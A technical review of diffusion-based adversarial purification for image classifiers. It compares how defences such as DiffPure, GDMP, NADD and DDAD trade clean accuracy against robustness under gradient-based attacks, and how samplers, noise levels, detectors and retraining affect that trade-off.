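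CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes instead of ten, and the clean-accuracy loss is three times as large. With more classes, the differences between similar ones tend to be finer, and noise hides fine differences first. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, yet its loss is under 5 points. Its images have far more pixels, so the denoiser can combine more evidence about each object, as in the four-pixel example. The ImageNet classifier may also be less sensitive to changes in the image, so image size is probably only part of the explanation.

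Li and colleagues' results for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, suggest a loss in between. The undefended classifier scored 69.49%, and ADBM, their own purifier, lowered this to 59.6%, a loss of 9.9 points. ADBM's clean accuracy was 0.6 points below DiffPure's on CIFAR-10, 0.4 below on SVHN and 2.2 above on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. If the gap on Tiny-ImageNet is in the same range, DiffPure would lose roughly 9 to 12 points there.

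Nie and colleagues did not report undefended accuracy for the classifiers in their original tests, but later work allows an estimate for CIFAR-10. Chen and Lu took their WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench, a public collection of models, and say that they followed earlier studies in doing so. If Nie and colleagues used the same weights, their clean accuracy of 89.02% with purification is a loss of 5.8 points. For WideResNet-70-16, Nie and colleagues measured 90.07%, about 7 points below the undefended 97.02% that Li and colleagues reported for the same design.

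Combining accuracies from different papers is unsafe for ImageNet. Nie and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 67.79% with a ResNet-50. Subtracting this from Lei and colleagues' undefended accuracy of 80.55% would give a loss of 12.8 points, but Lei and colleagues' own results give a loss of 4.8. ResNet-50 classifiers can differ in accuracy because developers have released several sets of weights for the same architecture. Chen and Lu's statement that diffusion purifiers lose around 10 points on ImageNet has the same weakness, because they compare their own undefended classifier with clean accuracies copied from another paper.

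### More noise, more errors

Defenders control the clean-accuracy loss mainly through the noise level t*. Li and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 while keeping five deterministic reverse steps, and attacked each version with full-gradient PGD and EOT at the 8/255 limit. The losses below are relative to the undefended clean accuracy of 97.02%.

| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Loss in points | Robust accuracy |
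|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 4.6 | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 5.8 | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 6.0 | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 7.2 | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 7.6 | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 9.1 | 49.02% |

Increasing the forward steps from 100 to 150 raises the noise from about 43 to 66 levels, relative to the image. This doubles the clean-accuracy loss and raises robust accuracy by 6.9 points. If these two accuracy changes held for every input, the extra noise would benefit a defender once about 40% of inputs were attacks of this strength. The differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be chance, but each trend keeps the same direction across all six rows.

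Nie and colleagues also found that, with random denoising, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at 0.1. When they drew t* at random for each image from between 0.075 and 0.125, clean accuracy was 88.04%, even though the average t* was still 0.1. If accuracy fell linearly with noise, it would have stayed at 89.02%, so each further increase in noise probably does more damage than the one before, as in the two-class example.

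On ImageNet, the decline seems to start later. Lei and colleagues tested their one-step purifier on 500 images. Clean accuracy stayed between 81.2% and 81.4% from 20 to 100 forward steps, then fell to 79.2% at 200 and 76.6% at 250. Their purifier also receives an edge map of the original image, which protects shapes from the noise, so DiffPure's accuracy would probably decline sooner.

Robust accuracy cannot keep rising as more noise is added. Kang and colleagues point out that if many clean images are misclassified after purification, attacked ones will be too, and they found the best robustness at moderate noise levels. The location of this peak depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit, Nie and colleagues found it at t* = 0.075, but they used adjoint gradients, which later work found unreliable. Under Li and colleagues' stronger attack, robustness was still rising at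 t* = 0.15. A defender who had relied on the earlier test would have chosen less noise and kept more clean accuracy, but would have been easier to attack.

Repeating the purification has a similar effect to adding noise. When Lee and Kim kept the forward process at 100 steps and varied the number of rounds, each extra round lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. Each round covers details with noise and regenerates them, starting from an image that the previous round has already altered. However, in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), clean accuracy stayed stable from 50 to 1,000 forward steps when the input image guided the denoising.

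### Images unlike the purifier's training data

Chen and Lu attribute the loss to a difference in how developers train classifiers and diffusion models. Developers train classifiers on rotated, recoloured or blended images so that the classifiers learn to recognise unusual versions of objects. Developers usually leave out these changes when training diffusion models, because a model trained on altered images will generate altered images. Purification then pulls an unusual but recognisable image towards the more ordinary photographs in the diffusion model's training set, which can remove features the classifier relied on.

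To support this, they use Nie and colleagues' proof that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and apply it to ordinary and unusual images. But the proof concerns whole distributions and doesn't predict how many individual labels will change, so their argument depends on the experiments.

The most direct experiment changed the colours of ImageNet photographs to match those of 20 sample images. With DiffPure and two related diffusion purifiers, accuracy on the recoloured, unattacked images fell about twice as far as with MAEP, Chen and Lu's own purifier, which is not a diffusion model. MAEP learns to turn attacked images back into their clean originals and adds no noise when it purifies. Recolouring leaves shapes in place, so the noise that diffusion purifiers add should hide roughly as much evidence about the class as before. The diffusion model's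 training therefore better explains the extra loss. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour as one of DiffPure's two main limitations.

MAEP's clean accuracy was 92.3% on CIFAR-10, about 4 points above DiffPure's, and 73.67% on CIFAR-100, almost 12 points above. MAEP also changes images much less, with a typical error of about 5 levels on ImageNet against DiffPure's 14. Its higher accuracy could come from preserving details that noise would obscure, from avoiding random replacements, or from producing images that suit the classifier. Chen and Lu's experiments don't separate these explanations. They also used only transferred attacks, so it is unclear whether such small changes would protect a classifier against an adaptive attack.

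Two of Chen and Lu's own results fit poorly with the explanation that purification pulls images towards the diffusion model's training set. If it did, a model trained on different classes should reduce clean accuracy more. When they purified CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 94.50%, almost the same as the undefended 94.78%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 81.00% after purification with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but only 61.98% with the model trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

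These cross-dataset figures are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on about 200 images. At that size, the margin of error for the 81.00% figure is about 5 points, far too small to explain a gap of 19. The gap more likely arose because the borrowed models changed the images less. Accuracy under transferred AutoAttack at 8/255 was lower with them, at 69.00% instead of 89.45% on CIFAR-10 and 40.00% instead of 61.19% on CIFAR-100, as expected if they left more of the attack in place. If that is the reason for the gap, the amount of change matters more than the training set, at least for datasets as similar as these.

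A better test would be to retrain the classifier on purified images. Any accuracy this recovered would have been lost because purified images differ from the classifier's original training images, since retraining cannot restore details lost to the noise.

### Labels that depend on small details

The loss also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Nie and colleagues purified face photographs from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and tested one classifier that detected eyeglasses and another that detected smiles. When they raised t* from 0.4 to 0.5, clean accuracy fell only from 93.87% to 93.77% for eyeglasses, but from 89.78% to 87.62% for smiles. The shape of a mouth is a subtle feature, and if it is lost, the denoiser can produce a convincing face with a different expression.

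Purification still lowered accuracy on the eyeglasses task, though. A purifier based on a different kind of generative model, which reproduced its input too closely to protect against attack, left clean accuracy at 99.43% on the same task. DiffPure at t* = 0.4 had therefore probably lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Thin frames may disappear at that noise level while thick ones survive even at 0.5, which would explain why raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 made so little difference.

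## Ways to win back clean accuracy

Errors caused by randomness in the denoising are the easiest to undo, because a second run with fresh noise may restore a detail that the first run got wrong. Averaging the classifier's scores over several runs therefore recovers some accuracy. In Lee and Kim's test with 200 forward steps, averaging 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points over a single run, while robust accuracy under PGD with EOT at the 8/255 limit stayed about the same.

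The size of the gain is consistent with the two-class example, in which random sampling added 1.1 percentage points of error at a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and 6.6 points at 1. Averaging removes only this added error, so it helps most at high noise levels.

Forty runs take 40 times as many network evaluations as one, or 8,000 per image if each run uses all 200 reverse steps, but the returns diminish. If there are two possible labels and the classifier picks the right one on 70% of an image's purified copies, a majority vote over 11 copies is right 92% of the time, and a vote over 41 copies more than 99%. Lee and Kim's 4,700-evaluation schedule uses ten runs.

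Averaging probably leaves robust accuracy about the same because it helps on some inputs and hurts on others. PGD with EOT searches for a change to the input that makes the average over many runs wrong. When the attack succeeds, a single run might still give the right label by chance, but averaging removes that chance. Averaging also removes the occasional wrong label on inputs where the attack fails.

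Deterministic denoising also removes the randomness without adding evaluations, but it lowers robustness. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that switching DiffPure from a stochastic to a deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 89.71% to 91.54% but lowered robust accuracy under PGD with EOT from 47.98% to 37.50%. Li and colleagues, using full gradients, found a better tradeoff, with clean accuracy rising by 3.0 points and robust accuracy falling by 4.6.

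### Holding the output close to the input

Noise hides details from the denoiser, but the defender still has the original input, which contains them. GDMP, the guided purifier, steers the denoising by moving the image slightly closer to the input at each reverse step. This adds little computation, since comparing two images takes far less work than running the network.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with two distance measures, the squared difference between pixel values and structural similarity. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the image. Both attacks in the table use the 8/255 limit, and PGD uses surrogate gradients.

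| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance by structural similarity raised clean accuracy by 6 points. It lowered robustness by about 1 point under BPDA but by almost 32 points under the stronger attack, so a test with BPDA alone would have missed most of the loss. The classifier probably scored about 94.8% without a purifier, as in Chen and Lu's test. The guidance therefore removed nearly all the clean-accuracy loss, but it also removed nearly all the protection.

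Both effects have the same cause. Suppose the attacked input is x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the attacker's change, and the denoiser alone would produce d. In simplified form, guidance of strength w gives the blend

(1 − w) · d + w · (x + δ) = (1 − w) · d + w · x + w · δ

The guidance weight w multiplies both the clean image x and the perturbation δ, so a defender who increases w to recover more detail also recovers more of the attack. Distance from the input also wrongly ranks the attacked image ahead of the clean one, because the attacked image is at distance zero while the clean image may be 8 levels away in every pixel value.

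The problem is worse on large photographs. On ImageNet at the 4/255 limit, Sun and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 74.22% for GDMP and 68.23% for DiffPure. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy fell to 0.39% for GDMP and 30.34% for DiffPure.

A purifier can instead set a hard limit on how far it moves the image. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches within a fixed radius of the input for an image that a score network can reconstruct well after small amounts of noise are added. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a full-strength attack at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74, so a radius of 2 is barely enough to undo it. Increasing the radius from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68% and raised robust accuracy from 48.17% to 69.08%.

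The attack was a 20-step BPDA in which the attacker knew all the purifier's random draws. The robust accuracy under this attack may be far too high, since BPDA missed most of GDMP's weakness, but the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is still clear.

### More noise, with a pull that stops

*NADD* (January 2026) still corrects the image towards the input, but changes the correction's target and when it ends. The purifier first adds far more noise than DiffPure, with a standard deviation of 16 rather than 0.34, assuming both scale pixels from −1 to 1. An ordinary diffusion purifier could not recover the picture from this much noise. In *NADD*'s example images, a panda loses its recognisable structure at that noise level without the correction.

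The purifier then picks a random target from a ring-shaped region around the input, between a minimum and a maximum distance away. At each reverse step, it mixes the denoiser's update with a move towards the target. The weight on the target shrinks as the noise falls and drops to zero below a set noise level. The denoiser then works without the target, which gives it a chance to replace any part of the attack that the pull towards the target restored.

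When the pull was never stopped, robust accuracy was close to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping the pull earlier in the denoising raised robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks but lowered clean accuracy, so the trade-off remains. The best stopping point for these attacks was a noise level of 0.585, which is still above the level at which DiffPure starts.

With the correction, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.22%, almost the same as the 90.07% that Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure with the same classifier design. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was 59.52%, compared with DiffPure's 46.84%. The correction therefore mainly allowed the purifier to use more noise without losing more clean accuracy.

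On ImageNet, NADD raised clean accuracy to 76.23%, from DiffPure's 71.48%. Its reported robust accuracy at the 4/255 limit is 44.23%, but it is unclear which attack produced that figure. *NADD* lists AutoAttack for every method in the comparison, yet the figures for the earlier purifiers are Lee and Kim's results under PGD with EOT. If the 44.23% does come from AutoAttack, it is probably too high, because on CIFAR-10 NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points more than under PGD.

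NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model designed for fewer steps, and takes 29. Its CIFAR-10 tests passed gradients through the whole defence, but *NADD* does not test attacks tailored to its noise and correction, which it leaves to future work.

### Less noise for images that look clean

Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each input, since a clean image needs no noise. In one of their examples, the classifier labels an image of a dog as a frog when purification uses 100 forward steps, but labels it correctly when purification uses 60.

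Their method relies on the length of the score vector, which the network already estimates during denoising. Images that the model finds improbable tend to have longer scores, and attacked images have longer scores than clean ones. The score depends on the noise level at which the network evaluates it, so the method averages the score over a range of low noise levels and takes the length of the average, n. It then sets the number of forward steps to

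t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the average of n over 5,000 clean images, t* is DiffPure's usual 100 steps, b is a small adjustment and τ controls how sharply the noise changes with n. If b is zero, a typical clean image with n = μ gets half the maximum, or about 50 forward steps, which reduces the noise from about 43 levels to 22. An image with a much longer score gets close to the full 100 steps.

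On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, this method raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29%. Robust accuracy rose from 47.98% to 48.63% under a PGD attack with EOT that accounted for the adjustable noise. That gain is too small to matter, but it is important that robustness didn't fall, since lowering the noise for every image would normally make attacks easier. The method also raised the clean accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier by 3.45 points and left its robust accuracy about the same. On ImageNet, it raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by 2.02 points.

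This result depends on attacked images continuing to have scores with large norms. PGD raises the classifier's error, but an attacker could also try to keep n low so that the purifier uses less noise. Doing both within the same pixel limit may be difficult, but testing this attack would give a better measure of the defence.

Calculating the scores also takes time. On an A100 GPU, the time per image rose from 3.93 to 4.47 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.98 to 14.44 seconds on ImageNet, so the score calculation added more time than any shorter denoising saved.

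The noise level can also vary within one image. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise to the regions the classifier relies on most and weak noise elsewhere. To find those regions, the method runs the classifier once on the input and makes a mask of where its internal activations are strongest. In the setting with the highest robust accuracy, the noise level was 0.2 inside the mask and 0.05 outside it.

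A diffusion model is designed for images with equal noise everywhere, so the denoising has two stages. The first stage denoises only the masked regions and takes the rest from the input, adding noise to match the current step. Once the masked regions reach the lower noise level, the second stage denoises the whole image normally. To make the regions fit together, the purifier adds noise back and removes it again once per step, which doubles the number of model evaluations. An earlier technique repeated this about 20 times per step. Doing it only once cut the time for a ten-step purification from 64 seconds to 7.

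With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the purifier reached 93.16% clean accuracy and 59.38% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 80.45%. For DiffPure, Lee and Kim report 90.07% clean accuracy and 46.84% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT, although Pei and colleagues list the robust figure as 56.84%. Some of the improvement may come from Pei and colleagues' use of a newer diffusion model than Lee and Kim's.

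This design puts strong noise on the regions that matter most to the classifier, where it could do more damage than in the background because those regions also hold most of the evidence about the class. On SVHN, clean accuracy was 90.04%, compared with 95.55% for Lee and Kim's purifier, while robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was higher, at 62.50% compared with 49.65%. A house number is a few strokes on a plain surface, so a mask over the digits probably puts the strong noise on nearly everything the classifier needs.

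The mask may also make the defence look stronger than it is, because each region is either inside the mask or outside it, and this hard cut-off gives PGD no useful gradient. An attacker who found another way to shift the mask could steer the strong noise away from the perturbation.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) criticises per-image and uneven noise for following largely fixed or heuristic rules. Its purifier varies the noise by spatial frequency, adding more at the frequencies where images are most vulnerable to attack.

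### Purifying only suspicious images

A defender could go further and send images that look clean straight to the classifier. This avoids all three causes of clean-accuracy loss for those images, and it saves the cost of purifying them. If a detector costs k evaluations and the purifier costs N, the average cost per image is

k + N × [(1 − q) × a + q × d]

where q is the share of inputs under attack, a is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, and d is the share of attacked images that it catches.

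For example, suppose a detector uses one evaluation, flags 5% of clean images and catches 90% of attacks. If 1% of inputs are attacks and purification takes 100 evaluations, the average per input is 1 + 100 × (0.0495 + 0.009), or about 6.9 evaluations. A clean-accuracy loss of 4.5 points would shrink to about 0.2 if the wrongly flagged images are no harder to purify than others. But the attacks that the detector misses reach the classifier unpurified. If the classifier gets 45.83% of the caught attacks right after purification and none of the missed ones, robust accuracy is 41.2%.

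The 90% detection rate would not hold against an attacker who looks for changes that both evade the detector and fool the classifier. If such a change exists for every image, robust accuracy falls to zero, however good the purifier is. An attacker can also send images that trigger the detector without trying to fool the classifier. Each of these images requires 101 evaluations, so a service with only enough hardware for the average load could be overwhelmed.

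*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a selective defence that uses a one-pass denoising network instead of a diffusion model. A detector compares a batch of incoming images with a batch of known clean ones. If the statistical difference is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, the denoiser cleans the whole batch first.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' defence had 94.16% clean accuracy, and 67.53% robust accuracy under a PGD attack with EOT on the whole defence, including its detector. On ImageNet, it had 78.61% clean accuracy, and 53.85% robust accuracy at the 4/255 limit. Unlike DiffPure, it needs adversarial examples for training, although Zhang and colleagues trained it on a different attack from the ones they used for testing.

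Zhang and colleagues argue that trying to fool the detector works against the attacker's goal of causing errors. They prove that the error rate on attacked images is at most the error rate on clean images plus a measure of the distance between the distributions of clean and attacked images. To fool the detector, the attacker has to bring the distributions closer together, which lowers this upper bound on the error rate.

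However, the distance in the proof captures every possible difference between the two distributions, whereas the detector estimates one learned statistic from about 100 images. An attacker needs to lower only that statistic, and the distance in the proof could stay large. The successful test against PGD is therefore better evidence for the defence than the theorem.

Working in batches also makes the detector easier to evade. When Zhang and colleagues mixed attacked and clean images, overall accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80% as the attacked share approached 30%, because the detector often classified the whole batch as clean. A single attacked image among 99 clean ones would barely change the batch's statistics, so it would probably reach the classifier unaltered. The headline robust accuracy was measured on batches made up entirely of attacked images, which the detector recognises most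 easily.

The detector also becomes unstable with small batches, and clean accuracy stabilized only when batches reached about 100 images. Zhang and colleagues suggest queuing single images until there are enough to test, which makes each user wait.

A detector that judges one image at a time would avoid the queue. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) describes a test of this kind for protecting an image generator rather than a classifier. The test scores each image by how badly a diffusion model reconstructs it, and images that score below a threshold get less processing. The threshold is the average score of 1,000 clean images, so a large share of clean images would still score above it. A higher threshold would spare more clean images but let more attacks through.

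### Retraining the classifier on purified images

The remaining cause of loss is that purified images look different from the ones the classifier learned from. A developer can treat it directly by purifying the training set and training the classifier on the results. Hoang and colleagues do this with the loss

½ · ℓ(h(x), y) + ½ · ℓ(h(x_pur), y)

where h is the classifier, y is the correct label, x is a training image, x_pur is its purified version and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The classifier learns to label both versions correctly, so it should keep its accuracy on ordinary images.

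Purifying the training images happens once and adds no computation at prediction time. With DiffPure, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 5 million evaluations of the diffusion model. That is about 61 hours at 0.044 seconds per evaluation, based on Li and colleagues' timings, and less with large batches. Hoang and colleagues' purifier needs much more computation. For each prediction, it makes two gradient calculations at each of 232 noise levels, with four noisy copies each time, for a total of 1,856 forward passes and as many backward passes. It skips one of the two calculations for training images, which halves the work.

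Hoang and colleagues did not report results for the same purifier with an ordinary classifier, so the gain from retraining is unknown. Their results suggest, however, that retraining can't remove the whole loss. The classifier was trained on images purified with a radius of 3, yet its clean accuracy at that radius was only 85.68%, and it did better at a radius of 2, where purification changed the images less. Purification had probably removed or altered the features that identified the class of some images.

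Retraining also ties the classifier to one purifier. A developer who later changes the noise level or the diffusion model may have to purify the training set and train the classifier again.

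## Fewer denoising steps with the same network

DiffPure spends nearly all of its computation on about 100 runs of the denoising network, so the simplest way to reduce that computation is to run the network fewer times. Whether this works depends on the sampler. On CIFAR-10, a deterministic sampler does almost as well with one step as with 100, while a random one can lose most of its clean accuracy when the number of steps is reduced.

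### One DDPM step and one DDIM step

Both samplers use the same network output, an estimate ε_θ of the noise in a noisy image x_t at noise level t. The score in the DiffPure update is a rescaled form of this estimate, s = −ε_θ / √(1 − α_t), where α_t is the value of α at level t.

A DDPM step undoes one of the 1,000 forward steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, write it as

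x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

where β_t is the small amount of noise variance that forward step t added and z is fresh noise. At t = 100, β_t is about 0.0021. The step subtracts about 2% of the estimated noise and then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.046, or 6 levels out of 255. The total noise barely moves, from 0.322 to 0.319. The formula relies on the step being small, because only then is the distribution of the slightly cleaner image close to a bell curve.

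A DDIM step goes from level t to any lower level s in two moves:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

x_s = √α_s · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_s) · ε_θ

The first line estimates the clean image by solving the noising formula for it. The second line noises that estimate again, but only up to level s, and reuses the estimated noise where the forward process would draw new noise. Level s need not be close to t. If the network's estimate were exactly right, x_s would be exactly right for a step of any length. Extra steps help only because the network receives a less noisy image each time and can correct its estimate.

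Now let the jump go all the way to zero. There α₀ = 1, so the second line reduces to x̂₀ and the whole purification is

x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

A single DDIM step to zero noise is the same calculation as one-shot denoising, which estimates the clean image in one pass. Li and colleagues use this equivalence in a proof about their own retrained network.

One-shot denoising gives a slightly different result from many small steps. Training minimizes the network's squared error, so its single estimate approximates the average of all the plausible originals. In the two-class example, where +1 is a cat and −1 a dog, a noisy value of 0.1 meant a 69% chance of a cat. One-shot denoising would return 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, while many small deterministic steps would end at +1. A classifier that only checks the sign would give the same answer for both values, but one trained only on +1 and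 −1 might misread 0.38. In an image, this averaging looks like blur, which gets worse as the noise increases.

### From 100 steps to one

Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with its original network and 100 forward steps, changing only the sampler and the number of reverse steps. They attacked it using PGD with EOT and full gradients, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They do not report robust accuracy for DDPM with one or two reverse steps.

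| Reverse steps | DDIM clean | DDPM clean | DDIM robust | DDPM robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.50% | 90.49% | 41.21% | 45.83% |
| 10 | 92.18% | 84.77% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 92.38% | 68.75% | 42.16% | 31.25% |
| 2 | 91.79% | 29.10% | 41.02% | – |
| 1 | 91.80% | 17.58% | 41.41% | – |

With DDIM, cutting the steps from 100 to one lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Most of the drop occurs between 100 steps and ten, and the differences below ten are within the test's standard deviation of about one point. Robust accuracy doesn't change in any consistent direction. The undefended classifier has a clean accuracy of 97.02%. Purifying with one deterministic step lowers this by 5.2 points, less than the 6.5 points lost with DiffPure's usual 100 random steps.

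A second set of runs in the same study tests attacks under l1 and l2 limits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to an image at 12, and the l2 limit caps their Euclidean length at 1.

| DDIM steps | Clean | Robust, l-infinity 8/255 | Robust, l1 12 | Robust, l2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 42.7% | 44.5% | 60.9% |
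| 1 | 92.3% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% |

The flat columns are stronger evidence than they might seem, because a one-step purifier is the easiest kind to attack properly. Computing its exact gradient requires backpropagating through the network only once, and the same attack needs 4,000 network evaluations per image instead of 400,000. If the long chain had only made a weakness harder to find, removing it should have lowered robust accuracy.

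### Why the random sampler collapses

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness that DDPM adds on the way back. A worked step shows how much damage it can do. The DiffPure update was

x ← x + ½β(t)Δ · [x + 2s(x, t)] + √(β(t)Δ) · z

and Nie and colleagues used a step size Δ of 0.001. Suppose a defender sets Δ to 0.1 and tries to return from t* = 0.1 in one go. The noise schedule gives β(0.1) = 2.09, so β(t)Δ is 0.209 and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of √0.209, or about 0.46. The forward process had added only 0.32.

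The step also subtracts too much noise. The first part of the bracket enlarges the image slightly, which raises the old noise from the forward process from 0.32 to 0.36, and the score term then subtracts 0.65. Even if the network estimates the noise perfectly, this leaves the old noise at −0.29, with its sign reversed. Adding the fresh noise of 0.46 brings the total to √(0.29² + 0.46²), or about 0.54. The purified image therefore has 69 levels of noise, compared with 41 before denoising.

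The same rule works well with 100 small steps. Each step removes noise at twice the rate a deterministic sampler would and adds some back, which later steps then remove. With a single step, there are no later steps to remove the added noise. The same calculation with a perfect network leaves about 46 levels of noise with two steps, 17 with five, 8 with ten and 1.4 with 100. In the DDPM column, clean accuracy is lower when more noise remains.

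Deterministic denoising tolerates the same crude treatment. The deterministic equation that Nie and colleagues tested has no random term and half the weight on the score:

x ← x + ½β(t)Δ · [x + s(x, t)]

One step of size 0.1 now subtracts 0.32 of the noise from the 0.36 present. It leaves 0.03, or 4 levels.

It is less certain that this happened in the experiment. Li and colleagues give the DDIM update for any number of steps, but they don't give a DDPM update for a small number of steps. They treat DDPM and the stochastic differential equation behind DiffPure as interchangeable because they consider the differences negligible. That assumption is reasonable for 100 steps but poor for two.

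At least one common version of DDPM can't have produced their result. Lee and Kim use a single formula for both samplers:

x_s = √α_s · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_s − σ²) · ε_θ + σ · z

σ = η · √((1 − α_s) / (1 − α_t)) · √(1 − α_t / α_s)

Setting η to 0 gives DDIM and setting it to 1 gives DDPM. However long the jump, the variances of the old and fresh noise add up to 1 − α_s, the right amount for level s. Going from 100 forward steps to 50, for instance, old noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 and fresh noise with one of 0.15 combine to give the required 0.17. On the last step α_s is 1, so σ is zero and the sampler adds no noise. One-step DDPM is then identical to one-step DDIM, and Li and colleagues would have measured about 91.8% instead of 17.58%.

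They must have used some other discretisation. The crude step above fits the pattern, and so does a rule that estimates the clean image correctly but also adds noise on the final step, which would leave noise of about 41 levels after a single step. In either case, the classifier receives a visibly noisy image.

Lee and Kim's results also suggest that the collapse comes from a fault in one update rule. With five denoising steps and little forward noise, they found DDPM more robust than DDIM, whereas DDPM is 11 points worse in the five-step row from Li and colleagues. A developer who wants a few random steps can probably avoid the collapse by using the formula that keeps the total noise at the correct level.

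*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* goes further by drawing from a new random noisy version of the image at each step, whereas DDPM keeps part of the old noise and DDIM keeps all of it. The paper reports a robustness advantage of more than 20% under what it calls a strong attack, with sampling ten times faster. But the method also uses the input image to guide the denoising, and similar guidance reduced GDMP's robust accuracy by more than a third under PGD with EOT, so the size of the advantage needs an independent test.

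### Is random denoising worth its cost?

The original argument for random denoising was that its robust accuracy was 31 points higher than that of deterministic denoising. Nie and colleagues suggested that deterministic paths give an attacker a much more predictable target. Later tests found a much smaller gap. The table lists results on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, all with t* at or near 0.1.

| Measured by | Attack | Random | Deterministic | Gap in points |
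|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradient | 70.64% | 39.86% | 30.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | PGD with EOT | 47.98% | 37.50% | 10.5 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | 44.77% | 37.15% | 7.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD with EOT, 20 adjustments, 10 runs | 47.27% | 42.19% | 5.1 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT, full gradient | 45.83% | 41.21% | 4.6 |

The deterministic figure from 2022 was about right, and stronger attacks have moved it by only a few points in either direction. The random figure has fallen by more than 20 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from the first attack's weakness against random denoising.

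A smaller advantage of 5 to 10 points survives in every study, so it is probably real. It comes at the expense of clean accuracy, which was 85.94% with random denoising and 88.38% with deterministic denoising in Liu and colleagues' table. (Their text describes both differences the other way round, but the table agrees with the other studies.)

Nie and colleagues tried a third sampler, based on Langevin dynamics, a random search for more probable images. It skips the forward noising and uses the network only to compute the score at zero noise. Although the sampler is random throughout, its robust accuracy was 38.54%, no better than deterministic denoising. Randomness in the sampler was evidently not enough by itself, even under an attack that random defences tended to withstand.

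The advantage is small partly because a deterministic purifier is still random. It draws fresh noise in the forward process for every input, and only the denoising is deterministic. When Liu and colleagues averaged the attacker's gradient over ten runs instead of using one, robust accuracy fell by 13.0 points with the random sampler and by 12.4 with the deterministic one. If the noise added during denoising were the attacker's main obstacle, averaging should have helped much more against the random sampler.

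They then gave the attacker the random draws, as if the defender's random-number seed had leaked. An attacker who knew only the forward noise defeated the deterministic purifier almost completely, because that noise was its only source of randomness. The random purifier kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a robust accuracy of 16.8% for diffusion purifiers once the attacker controls for all the randomness.

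Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers withstand attacks mainly because attackers can't predict the noise, and that they are weak at removing an attack. If a defender switches to one deterministic step, all of this protection depends on a single draw of forward noise, which has to stay secret and unpredictable.

### The better sampler depends on the noise level

Lee and Kim compared the samplers at two noise levels, attacking with PGD and EOT under a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attacker could compute gradients through either sampler, regardless of which one the defender used.

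| Forward steps | Defender's sampler | Attack through the same sampler | Attack through the other sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | DDPM | 44.77% | 46.68% |
| 100 | DDIM | 37.15% | 40.51% |
| 200 | DDPM | 50.43% | 52.15% |
| 200 | DDIM | 51.29% | 53.63% |

At 100 forward steps, random denoising leads by 7.6 points. At 200 steps the two methods are about equal, given standard deviations of about one point, and beyond 200 Lee and Kim found deterministic denoising better on both clean and robust accuracy. Going from 100 to 200 steps raises the noise from about 43 to 92 levels relative to the image. The forward process alone then probably supplies as much randomness as the defence can use, while the errors from random sampling keep growing.

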